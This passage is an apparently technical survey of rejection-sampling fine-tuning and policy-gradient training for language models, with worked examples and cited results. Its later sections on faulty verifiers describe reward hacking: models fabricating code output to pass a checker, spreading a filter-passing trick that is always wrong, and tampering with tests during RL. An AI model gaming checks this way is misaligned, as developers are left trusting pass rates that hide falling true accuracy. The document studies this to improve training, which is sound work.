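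The tasks probably exaggerate the advantage of hints. The base models' average accuracy on summaries was below the 14.3% expected from random guessing on a seven-point scale, so they rarely produced the scores that people gave. Rejection sampling can't reinforce scores that never appear, but a hint supplies them. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning which scores are common. Comparing the trained models with a constant guess of the most common score would help show how much of the gain comes from better reasoning. Lee and colleagues chose these tasks because the answer is a strong hint, and they expect hints to help less in complex mathematics. They leave a formal analysis of their algorithm to later work.

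### Drift from finite samples

Exact repetition with a pass-or-fail filter leaves p* unchanged only if the number of samples is unlimited. If training instead exactly reproduces the N accepted samples for one prompt, the model gives each response a probability equal to its share of those samples. We can measure the model's diversity by 1 − Σ p(y)², the probability that two draws from it differ.

When a model is refitted to N accepted samples, two draws from it come from the same sample, and are therefore identical, with probability 1/N. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as two draws from the old model. Each round therefore multiplies expected diversity by 1 − 1/N. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives the same rate for models trained repeatedly on their own output.

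In the five-response example, p* has a diversity of 0.64. After ten rounds, diversity falls to about 0.22 on average with N = 10, but only to 0.63 with N = 1,000. The pass rate stays at 1 throughout, so it doesn't reveal this loss. If the process continues long enough, only one answer remains by chance, which is y2 in 44% of cases, y3 in 36% and y1 in 20%.

This is an illustration, not a forecast for a real model. A language model shares parameters across prompts and doesn't copy its training set exactly, so the loss could be faster or slower. The size of the filter's effect also matters. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) describes a weak check that accepted 887 of 888 generated programs, only 73 of which also passed a stricter check. A round with the weak check would be almost pure imitation, and Zenil and colleagues argue that pure imitation gives a model no direction to improve in.

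Sampling error doesn't have to accumulate if the verifier can correct it. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) proves for linear regression that the initial error shrinks by a fixed factor each round, while sampling error stays at a level set by the number of samples per round. But regression has one correct set of coefficients. The verifier in the example treats y1, y2 and y3 equally, so it cannot restore their proportions.

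Adding data from outside the loop can help preserve diversity when filtering and fine-tuning are repeated. Ferbach and colleagues started with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and repeatedly retrained it on selected outputs. When they rewarded a classifier's confidence that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. Rewarding confidence in any class also made the class proportions increasingly uneven, although this reward did not specify a preferred class. When real images made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

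They prove that mixing in reference data limits the KL divergence from that data, but only if selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of images each user chooses between. If selected outputs make up one third of the training set, the theorem applies only for K = 2. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the analysis to preferences that change in response to the model, and again finds that reference data has a stabilising effect. For text, *No Model Required* (2026) cites experiments in which repeated fine-tuning reduced variety fastest in sentence structure and affected creative tasks most.

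### Repetition without a verifier

Some self-improvement methods replace the verifier with the model's own judgement. Huang, Block and colleagues call this sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024). In their main case, the reward is the log-probability that the base model assigns to a whole response. A developer draws N responses, keeps the most likely one, and fine-tunes the model on it.

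This cannot add information to the model, but it can reduce the computation needed to use the information already there. Finding the most likely response is intractable in the worst case, while calculating the probability of a given response is easy. As when training a model to imitate best-of-n, the developer then only has to do the search once, during training.

Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows with a coverage coefficient. To compute this coefficient, take 1 divided by the base model's probability of its most likely response to each prompt, then average over prompts. In their setting, fine-tuning on the best of N samples is close to the best possible method if the model can represent the best-of-N distribution. Methods that explore actively can sometimes avoid the dependence on coverage.

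Sharpening improves a model's answers only if its likely responses are good ones. Huang and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-Mini gave noticeably higher probabilities to correct solutions than to incorrect ones on MATH. They also found that choosing the likeliest of 50 samples often beat greedy decoding across a range of models and tasks. Fine-tuning on these likeliest samples preserved a significant gain on the combinations of model and task they tried.

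The five-response example shows the opposite case. Its most likely responses, y4 and y5, both fail. If each round weights responses by their base probability, the pass rate falls from 0.50 to 0.42 after one round and 0.31 after three, and it approaches zero with more rounds.

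## What rejected samples and discarded prompts contribute

In the five-response example, a filter discards half of the samples and every prompt whose samples all fail. Policy-gradient methods use some of this material, so experiments that compare them with filtered fine-tuning help show how much it contributes.

### One prompt and four responses

Suppose the base model produces four samples, y2, y4, y4 and y5, and only y2 passes. Filtered fine-tuning raises the log-probability of y2 and discards the other three. A policy gradient with a baseline b gives each passing sample a weight of 1 − b and each failing sample a weight of −b. If b is the group's mean reward, 0.25, then y2 gets a weight of 0.75 and each failing sample gets −0.25.

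Several methods differ only in b. Setting b = 0 gives filtered fine-tuning, setting b = 0.5 is equivalent to using rewards of +1 and −1 with half the step size, and setting b = 1 trains on failures alone. The table shows the total update from the four samples when each response has its own softmax parameter.

| Response | b = 0 | b = 0.25 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 (passes, not drawn) | −0.10 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.30 |
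| y2 (passes, drawn once) | +0.78 | +0.75 | +0.72 | +0.66 |
| y3 (passes, not drawn) | −0.18 | 0 | +0.18 | +0.54 |
| y4 (fails, drawn twice) | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.75 | −1.25 |
| y5 (fails, drawn once) | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The filtered update lowers y1 and y3, which are correct answers that were not sampled. Using the group mean as the baseline leaves them unchanged, and using a higher baseline raises them.

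These differences in direction average out over many fresh samples. A fixed baseline b adds −b times the average of ∇log q(y) to the expected update, where q is the policy, and that average is zero. The same cancellation disabled the KL penalty in some training code. The baseline does change the noise. The variance of a one-sample update, summed over the five parameters, is 0.37 with b = 0, 0.14 with b = 0.5 and 0.30 with b = 1.

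On fresh samples, failures do not change the average direction of training. Sampling noise still affects where training ends up, because an answer drawn by chance becomes more likely to be drawn again, at the expense of equally good answers.

### Comparing RAFT with GRPO

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested how much rejected samples and discarded prompts matter. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base and LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct on Numina-Math, a set of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, they drew four responses to each of 1,024 prompts. Their version of RAFT keeps every correct response instead of only the best one for each prompt.

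The same paper also introduces RAFT++, which adds two parts of PPO. It weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the response was sampled, which corrects for changes in the policy since then, and it clips that ratio. RAFT++ is therefore close to a policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline.

The methods treat prompts differently depending on how many of the four responses pass:

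| Method | All fail | Some pass | All pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT, RAFT++ | no update | raise passes | raise all |
| Reinforce, rewards +1 and −1 | lower all | raise passes, lower failures | raise all |
| GRPO | no update | raise passes, lower failures | no update |
| Reinforce-Rej | no update | raise passes, lower failures | no update |

Reinforce-Rej, Xiong and colleagues' own method, is plain Reinforce except that it discards prompts whose responses all pass or all fail. The scores below are accuracies averaged over 16 responses per test problem.

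| Method | Qwen, average | LLaMA, average | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, Minerva Math | Qwen, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 | 41.3 | 11.0 | 18.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | – | 76.0 | 31.2 | 39.3 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 | 77.4 | 40.8 | 38.6 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 | 79.0 | 39.3 | 39.1 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 | 80.1 | 40.7 | 40.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 | 80.2 | 44.9 | 43.3 |
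| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 | 81.3 | 45.5 | 42.2 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 | 81.9 | 44.2 | 43.1 |

GRPO beats plain RAFT by 4.0 points on Qwen and 2.5 on LLaMA. RAFT++ closes 3.8 and 1.7 points of those gaps without using any failed responses, so most of RAFT's disadvantage came from how it handled samples from a slightly older version of the model. With the importance ratio but no clipping, the method did worse than plain RAFT. The table doesn't report the spread across training runs, and the 0.1-point differences between GRPO and Reinforce-Rej are too small to rank them.

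RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed down once its entropy had settled at a low level. Its entropy fell much more quickly than GRPO's on both models. Xiong and colleagues conclude that failed samples help keep the policy exploring. They also found that raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 on LLaMA stabilised entropy and improved RAFT++ late in training, so training on failed samples is not the only way to slow the loss of entropy.

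### Where GRPO's advantage comes from

GRPO differs from Reinforce in several ways. To try to separate the effects of these differences, Xiong and colleagues trained LLaMA with six variants of Reinforce and judged each variant by its reward on the training problems.

- Dropping prompts whose responses all failed gave a large improvement.
- Dropping prompts whose responses all passed did not help much.
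- Dropping both gave slightly better reward and steadier entropy. This is Reinforce-Rej.
- Dividing by the standard deviation as well added little.
- Subtracting the mean reward, without explicitly dropping any prompts, increased the KL divergence from the initial model and did not improve reward.

"A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning" concludes that GRPO's main advantage over Reinforce is that it ignores prompts with no correct response. Developers had tended to credit its normalisation, or its use of failures in general. If the conclusion is right, filtered fine-tuning already had the most valuable part of GRPO, since it has always skipped these prompts. The paper also finds that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards helps little, which fits Liu and colleagues' result that removing this step left accuracy about the same.

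The last item in the list is hard to reconcile with this account. When every response to a prompt fails, subtracting the mean leaves each with an advantage of zero, so all-failed prompts have no effect in that variant either. The variant is also almost the same as GRPO. With one pass in four and rewards of +1 and −1, it gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5, against 1.73 and −0.58 for GRPO, and with two passes the advantages are identical. Yet GRPO scored 4.2 points higher than Reinforce on the LLaMA tests. Either some other detail of the implementation matters or the runs are noisy, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The ablation also covers only one small model, so it is worth repeating before anyone treats the question as settled.

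Xiong and colleagues suggest that prompts whose samples all fail do harm through high variance and misleading gradients. For fresh samples, the gradients are noisy but not misleading on average. If a prompt has a pass rate of 10%, about 66% of its groups of four samples contain no pass. With rewards of +1 and −1, these groups supply about 36% of the prompt's average update, in the right direction. If the model can never solve the prompt, they supply only noise. Dropping all-failed groups removes noise, but it also gives less weight to hard prompts that the model can sometimes solve.

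### Failures from an older policy

The cancellation that makes a baseline harmless requires samples from the current policy. With stored samples, pushing failures down can go on forever.

If a(y) is the model that generated the data and rewards are +1 and −1, applying Reinforce without correction maximises

Σ a(y) log q(y) over passing responses − Σ a(y) log q(y) over failing responses.

In the five-response example, the passing sum can rise by at most 0.35 from its starting value, but the failing sum's contribution can grow without limit. Cutting the probability of y4 from 0.25 to one in a million adds 3.1 to the objective, and cutting it to one in a trillion adds 6.6. With fresh samples, the policy would almost never produce y4 again and so would stop being penalized for it, but in a stored dataset y4 keeps appearing at its old rate. Because a real network shares parameters between responses,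 continually lowering y4's probability also damages acceptable text.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, propose a correction called TOPR. Passing responses get the ordinary SFT update. A failing response gets the update

−min( q(y)/a(y), 1 ) × ∇log q(y).

When the probability of y4 has fallen from 0.25 to 0.01, its weight is 0.04, so training pushes it down less strongly as it becomes less likely. They prove that this shrinking weight gives the objective an upper limit, and that any fixed minimum weight on failures would remove that limit.

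Under its formula, TOPR has the same target as filtered fine-tuning. As long as no failing response is more likely than it was under the old model, the objective equals the lower bound on the pass rate from reward-weighted regression, minus the policy's failure rate. The filtered distribution p* maximises the lower bound and has a failure rate of zero, so it is still the best policy. Failing responses matter when training stops early or the model cannot represent p*, because the failure-rate term then favours policies that fail less often.

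Le Roux and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, sampling 16 solutions to each training problem and training for one pass over them without a KL penalty. Uncorrected Reinforce improved at first, then collapsed into mostly unusable output. PPO stopped improving because clipping zeroes the gradient for samples whose probability has moved too far. DPO did better but finished well below TOPR. Training TOPR on passing samples alone was stable but substantially less accurate than training it on all samples. Part of TOPR's gain came from formatting, since it was the only one of the four methods that greatly reduced the number of responses that never stated an answer.

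The taper may matter less in practice than the theory suggests. Plain importance weighting, which multiplies every update by q(y)/a(y) with no upper limit, performed as well as TOPR in the default setting, which had about 33% failures and capped the size of each gradient. When Le Roux and colleagues raised the share of failures to 60% and loosened the cap, plain importance weighting harmed the model, leaving 31% of its solutions unusable, compared with 12% before training. TOPR also did worse than in the default setting, but still improved on the base model.

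They also varied the balance between passes and failures. On stored data, a baseline does change the objective, because it changes how much passes and failures count. With equal numbers of each and rewards of +1 and −1, a baseline of 0.6 gives passes a weight of 0.4 and failures 1.6, so passes have an effective share of 20%. Accuracy peaked at an effective share of 10–20% on both GSM8K and MATH, and on GSM8K it dropped markedly when the share exceeded 50%. The usual baseline, the mean reward, would be zero here and give a share of 50%.

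A related experiment drew 64 samples per problem, kept only one correct solution for each, and filled the rest of the training set with failures. After several rounds on GSM8K, this method reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarce.

### Training on failures alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, took the idea to its limit by training models only on their failures. They used 7,500 problems from MATH with eight samples each. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

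| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, successes weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on failures alone produced nearly all of the improvement in pass@1 and none of the loss in pass@256. Training on successes alone lowered pass@256 on MATH by almost six points. Xiong and colleagues measured only single-sample accuracy, which does not reveal lost diversity, so the near tie they found between RAFT++ and GRPO does not show that the two methods preserve diversity equally well.

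Zhu and colleagues explain the result token by token. When training lowers the probability of a sampled token, every alternative gains in proportion to its current probability, so the alternatives the model already rated most likely gain the most. Raising a sampled token's probability lowers that of every alternative, good or bad.

This describes a single update correctly, but the two objectives are the same. The total probabilities of passing and failing responses add up to 1, so maximising the first is the same as minimising the second. With exact averages over fresh samples, both runs would follow the same path, so the gap in the table must come from sampling noise, reused batches and clipping.

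The result does not carry over to every task. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, as the full method that trains on both successes and failures. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 40.8% to 68.7% when trained on failures alone, 70.3% on successes alone and 71.0% on both. On the SynLogic logic puzzles, it stayed at 1.5% when trained on failures alone, but rose to 24.8% on successes alone and 42.6% on both. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern on the puzzles.

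Wu and colleagues conclude that training only on failures works when the model is already good at the task. One of their results fits this poorly. They classify Llama as weak at mathematics, but it scored slightly higher on MATH500 after training only on failures (36.9%) than after training only on successes (35.7%).

The noise calculation suggests a similar rule based on the pass rate. If passes and failures have gradients of similar size, then at a pass rate of 1.5% a failure-only update has roughly 66 times the variance of a success-only update with the same average. At 63%, the base model's pass rate on MATH in the table, the failure-only update is less noisy. This is only a rough guide, since DAPO is also designed to avoid groups that all pass or all fail.

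*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces NOPO, which combines failure-only training with prompt selection. The method is designed for checks whose failures are reliable but whose passes may not be. It scales each failure's penalty by the fraction of its group that passed, so a group with no passes gets no update. In the paper's ablation, NOPO beat versions without this scaling, which supports Xiong and colleagues' finding about all-failed prompts.

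NOPO's benefit was in coverage. Qwen3-4B solved 51.1% of CodeContests programming problems within 512 attempts before training, 48.5% after GRPO and 67.0% after NOPO. With a single attempt, it solved 25.0% before training, 37.2% after GRPO and 26.9% after NOPO, so a developer who will show users one answer would choose GRPO here.

The experiments agree more closely on how to balance successful and failed samples. Zhu and colleagues gave successes a weight of 0.1. At a pass rate of 63%, this gives successes an effective share of about 15%, which is within the range that Le Roux and colleagues found best on stored data. Both studies used models that already passed fairly often, so neither supports such a low share of successes on tasks like SynLogic.

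### Useful reasoning in failed responses

A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain correct steps. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) shows this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Base on long solutions from a public R1 dataset. It reports that a model trained only on solutions with wrong answers did 5–10% worse than one trained only on correct solutions, but still far outperformed the standard instruction-tuned version on AIME 2024. The solutions came from a stronger model, so the student could learn how to work through problems from them even when the answer was wrong. A method that lowers the probability of whole failed responses also lowers the probability of these useful steps.

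The kind of failure also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reports that simple ways of adding negative samples often produced worse models than ordinary RL. Its method trains a separate model to write coherent solutions that end in a wrong answer. Using these solutions as negative samples beat every baseline across three models and seven benchmarks.

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) examines the text that models produce during training. It associates positive samples with the reuse of word sequences from earlier correct responses, and negative samples with sequences that have not appeared before. This is consistent with the entropy results, but the measure counts new sequences whether they are new ideas or new mistakes.

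## Where the justification weakens: faulty filters and random environments

The proofs so far cover only the responses that a filter accepts, which may not be the ones its designer wanted. If the verifier makes mistakes, a model that perfectly fits p* reproduces them. In tasks that involve tools or websites, some attempts also pass by luck.

### What a faulty verifier accepts

Suppose a verifier passes 95% of correct responses and 5% of wrong ones. If a fraction c of the base model's responses are correct, the correct share of the accepted samples is

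0.95c / (0.95c + 0.05(1 − c)).

| Correct before filtering | Accepted | Correct among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 14% | 68% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 16% |

The filter multiplies the odds of a correct response by 19 in every row, but on hard prompts the starting odds are so low that this isn't enough. Giving every prompt equal weight makes this worse, although there are otherwise good reasons to do it. If a dataset combines the 50% prompt and the 1% prompt, pooling all accepted samples gives a training set that is 87% correct, while weighting the two prompts equally gives one that is 56% correct.

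False rejections do less harm than false passes. For example, a strict verifier might pass 35% of correct responses and 5% of wrong ones, while a lenient one passes 95% and 65%. Both have a 30-point gap between the two rates, but if half the responses are correct, 87.5% of the strict verifier's accepted samples are correct, compared with 59% of the lenient one's. The strict verifier requires more sampling, and it may distort the mix of correct answers if it always rejects the same kind.

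Real verifiers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these errors. Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers had a precision of at least 99% but rejected 7–14% of correct answers on average, usually because of formatting or notation. Language models used as verifiers tend to accept too many wrong answers. On the MATH-500 benchmark, one of them accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. At those rates, if the base model is right 10% of the time, only 22% of the accepted samples would be correct.

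*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) combines the two kinds by having a small language model review the answers a rule-based checker rejects. The full method uses these reviews to estimate how often the checker rejects correct answers, and corrects the RL gradient accordingly. Filtered fine-tuning has no such correction. A developer who kept every rejected answer that the language model approved would recover some correct answers, but would also let in any wrong ones it approved by mistake.

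### Errors that repetition removes and errors that it keeps

Whether these mistakes shrink over repeated rounds depends on whether the verifier makes new ones each time. The table starts from a prompt with 10% correct responses and assumes an exact fit in every round. In both the middle and last columns, the verifier always passes the same wrong responses. It also rejects the same correct responses every time in the middle column, but rejects correct ones at random in the last.

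| Rounds | Independent errors | Fixed errors | Fixed false passes, random rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| 2 | 97.6% | 67.9% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 67.9% | 65.6% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 67.9% | 57.1% |

If the filter's errors are independent, a wrong response has to pass by chance in every round. In the last column, a wrong response that always passes slowly displaces the correct ones, which sometimes fail.

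Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a matching condition for GRPO with independent verifier errors. Wrong responses die out if the verifier passes correct responses more often than wrong ones, and take over if it passes them less often. Apart from this, noise affects only the speed of learning. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with artificial verifier errors, the outcome switched where the theory predicted. But the theory doesn't always hold. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed after 30% of the rewards were randomly flipped, although the theory predicts that this much noise would only slow learning.

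In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested checker errors that a model can learn to trigger. They trained models on sums of decimal numbers, which are easy to check exactly, and added errors to the checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning, as did rejecting correct answers in a particular format. When the checker accepted answers that were only close to correct, almost every response passed by about step 50 and progress stalled.

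In one set of tests, the checker passed any response that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened with it and mostly kept reasoning properly, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. When the word was "python", the model wrote code, made up the code's output, and fell to 0.6% accuracy. The collapse could happen even when the checker passed very few wrong answers at the start, so measuring its error rate before training would not have predicted the collapse.

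### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A verifier that checks only final answers can judge every answer correctly and still accept bad examples. *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025) reports a hand check of eight models' solutions to 50 problems. In 21 cases, or 5% of attempts, the answer was right but the solution was wrong. A filter would keep only the 211 attempts with right answers, and these 21 cases make up 10% of them. The weakest model, Mixtral 8x7B, gave four right answers, all with wrong solutions, so a filter would have kept only its faulty reasoning.

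Stronger models still reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, automatically checks the arithmetic that models write out. In five models with near-perfect final answers, the check flagged errors in 0.6% to 14.3% of correct answers, though models that show more arithmetic have more chances to make errors. The check can't detect a misstated rule when the response computes the right number. On olympiad problems, *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) finds that models often reach the answer by trial and error or by generalising from a few cases, and concludes that scoring final answers grossly overestimates their reasoning.

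It is less clear how much this harms training. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* showed that solutions with wrong answers can still teach a model useful steps, so the same is probably true of flawed solutions with right answers. For developers who want valid reasoning, *Beyond Correctness* (2025) proposes filtering on the steps as well, but the step checker then becomes another source of error. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which researchers trained a policy against a model that scores reasoning steps, and 43% of the reward gain disappeared when they rephrased the responses.

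### Over-optimising a learned reward

With a learned reward model, stronger selection can make the results worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models from the GPT-3 family. A 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model took the place of human judges and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on these labels, optimised against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

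The gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

RL: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β the later loss. Under best-of-n, the reward peaks at d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles the peak reward and quadruples the KL at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. RL took far more KL than best-of-n to raise the gold reward, and also to lower it.

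Ordinary noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average. The average gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward, but it never falls. It can fall only if the noise is of some other kind, or if the proxy has errors that optimisation can exploit, like the "python" error.

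Training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the RL formula also fits results from these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. A quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, calls the problem "fundamental and unavoidable" when the reward comes from a learned model.

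More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Spending more KL than about log M then brings little benefit and risks over-optimisation. In the simplest version of their model, where every comparison is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the upper bound by only 37%.

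They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square root of log M fitted the peak rewards closely, but in several settings plain log M fitted about as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The experiments selected among existing samples instead of training a policy, and used no human judges.

### Whether filtering limits the damage

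A single round of filtered fine-tuning limits the damage, because selection can't multiply a response's probability beyond the caps of 1/A1 and n. Keeping the best of 10 to 30 samples, a common range, moves the target at most 1.4 to 2.4 nats from the base model. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments went to about 10 nats.

Repeating the filtering removes this protection. Five exact rounds of best-of-16 are equivalent to one round of best-of-1,048,576, with a KL divergence of up to 12.9 nats from the original model. With a pass-or-fail filter, exact repetition on a fixed prompt moves the model no further than p*, but a model can learn a trick on one prompt and use it on others.

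Suppose 1% of attempts use a trick that always passes the filter but is always wrong, and the rest are honest attempts, which are correct 60% of the time and pass only when correct. If training changes only how often the model uses each approach, each round multiplies the odds of using the trick by 1/0.6.

| Rounds | Attempts using the trick | Pass rate | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 60.4% | 59.4% |
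| 3 | 4.5% | 61.8% | 57.3% |
| 6 | 17.8% | 67.1% | 49.3% |
| 9 | 50.1% | 80.0% | 30.0% |

The pass rate rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the verifier would see steady progress. If honest attempts succeed only 10% of the time, the trick accounts for more than half of all attempts after two rounds. Filtering therefore slows this kind of damage but doesn't prevent it, and stopping after a few rounds helps limit it.

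A few bad examples in the fine-tuning data can also affect later stages of training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned six models on data where only 1.2% of the responses cheated by tampering with the tests. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of later RL, and their true performance collapsed. Filtering the fine-tuning data by true reward removed the effect. However, they also report a case where incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward but left held-out accuracy unchanged, apparently because the policy had no way to exploit the gaps.

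This evidence comes from RL, so applying it to filtered fine-tuning is an extrapolation. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and none studied verifier errors in agent training.

### Luck in the filtered data

An agent's attempt includes text that the model didn't write, such as search results and error messages. The probability of the whole attempt is the product of the model's probabilities for each action and the environment's probabilities for each reply. Filtering conditions on both the actions and the replies, but training can change only the probabilities of the actions.

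Suppose the base model chooses each of two actions half the time, and one succeeds 50% of the time and the other 90%, so the model succeeds on 70% of attempts. As in the earlier example of careful reasoning and guessing, filtering multiplies each action's probability by its success rate divided by the overall success rate. This gives 0.5 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.357 for the weaker action and 0.643 for the stronger one. The new success rate is 0.357 × 0.5 + 0.643 × 0.9, or 75.7%.

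The trained model still fails 24.3% of the time, even though every attempt in its training data succeeded. The weaker action always worked in the data because the filter had discarded its failures. That luck is part of p*, and no policy can reproduce it, so even the best fit leaves a forward KL of 0.315 nats, down from 0.357 before training.

Further rounds help here even with an exact fit, whereas they don't when each response always passes or always fails. Each round multiplies the odds of the stronger action by 0.9/0.5, so the success rate reaches 80.6% after two rounds and 84.1% after three, and approaches 90% with more. A verifier with independent errors behaves the same way, since its 95% and 5% pass rates act as success rates.

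### When imitating successes is still an improvement

*The Applicability Limits of Rejection Sampling Fine-Tuning*, a blog post from ml-notes, proves that learning from lucky successes cannot make a policy worse when outcomes are pass-or-fail, which was the opposite of the expected result. Let the old policy choose action i with probability πi, and let qi be that action's success rate.

1. The old success rate is V = Σ πi qi.
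2. Filtering changes πi to πi qi / V, so the new success rate is Σ πi qi² / V.
3. The gain is (Σ πi qi² − V²) / V, which is the variance of the success rates divided by V.

Variance is never negative, so the success rate can't fall. In the example, the gain is 0.04/0.7, or 5.7 percentage points. The gain is zero if all actions work equally often.

For attempts with several steps, let qi be the chance of eventually succeeding if the model takes action i now and then follows the old policy. By the same calculation, switching to the new probabilities for one step never lowers the chance of success, whatever has happened so far. The policy improvement theorem, a standard result in RL, extends this to switching at every step.

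The proof is sound, with one small gap. The formula is undefined in situations from which the old policy never succeeds, because V is zero there. This is harmless, since a success rate of zero can't get lower. The proof also needs unlimited samples, an exact fit, and a model whose input includes everything in the history that affects success.

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, use the same update and variance argument for reward-weighted regression, of which filtering is a special case. They add that repeated rounds converge to an optimal policy, though their main proof assumes strictly positive rewards and a policy that can represent any distribution.

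When the model can't fit the data exactly, it matters which situations the data covers. Suppose a tool fails on 20% of attempts, and the model succeeds on 30% of those attempts and 90% of the rest. Only 7.7% of the successful attempts then include a tool failure, so the model gets the least practice at recovering from these failures.

The guarantee also fails once rewards are not just pass or fail. In an example from ml-notes, one action always earns 0.1 and another earns +1 or −1 with equal chance. A policy that picks each half the time averages 0.05. Keeping only rewards above 0.1 trains it to choose the second action every time, which lowers its average to zero. RAFT's rule of keeping the best sample has the same weakness. With four samples, the trained policy chooses the second action 69% of the time and averages 0.031.

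Preferring short successes can cause the same problem. For example, a model might use two tools equally often, both of which always succeed. One always takes four turns, and the other takes two turns half the time and ten otherwise. If a developer keeps only attempts of three turns or fewer, the model learns to use the second tool, and the average rises from five turns to six.

Keeping every attempt with a positive reward can also fail. If one action always earns 1, and another averages 10 but usually earns nothing, the filter favours the first because it counts successes regardless of how large the reward is. In the example from ml-notes, the average reward drops from 5.5 to 1.8.

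### How far imitation can fall short of the best policy

An improved policy can still be far from optimal. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) study models that learn from stored attempts which actions go with a given return (total reward), then choose the actions that go with a high return. They also analyse copying only the attempts with the highest returns, which is filtered fine-tuning with a return cutoff, and obtain nearly the same guarantees. Both methods need a nearly deterministic environment and enough high-return attempts in the data to come close to the best policy.

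If we set the free parameter in one of their examples to 0.1, a good action succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one succeeds 10% of the time. The policy that collected the data chose the good action on only 10% of attempts, so each action produced half of the successes. Imitating those successes raises the success rate from 18% to 50%, far below the possible 90%. More data from the same policy doesn't help, but collecting new attempts with the improved policy and filtering again raises the rate to 82%.

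Long tasks are difficult even without randomness. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task in which learning the better first move takes on the order of 10^(H/2) attempts, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is ten billion attempts. The task is hard because these methods judge each attempt as a whole, so they generally can't combine the good first half of one attempt with the good second half of another. Dynamic programming can combine them because it estimates the value of each situation separately.

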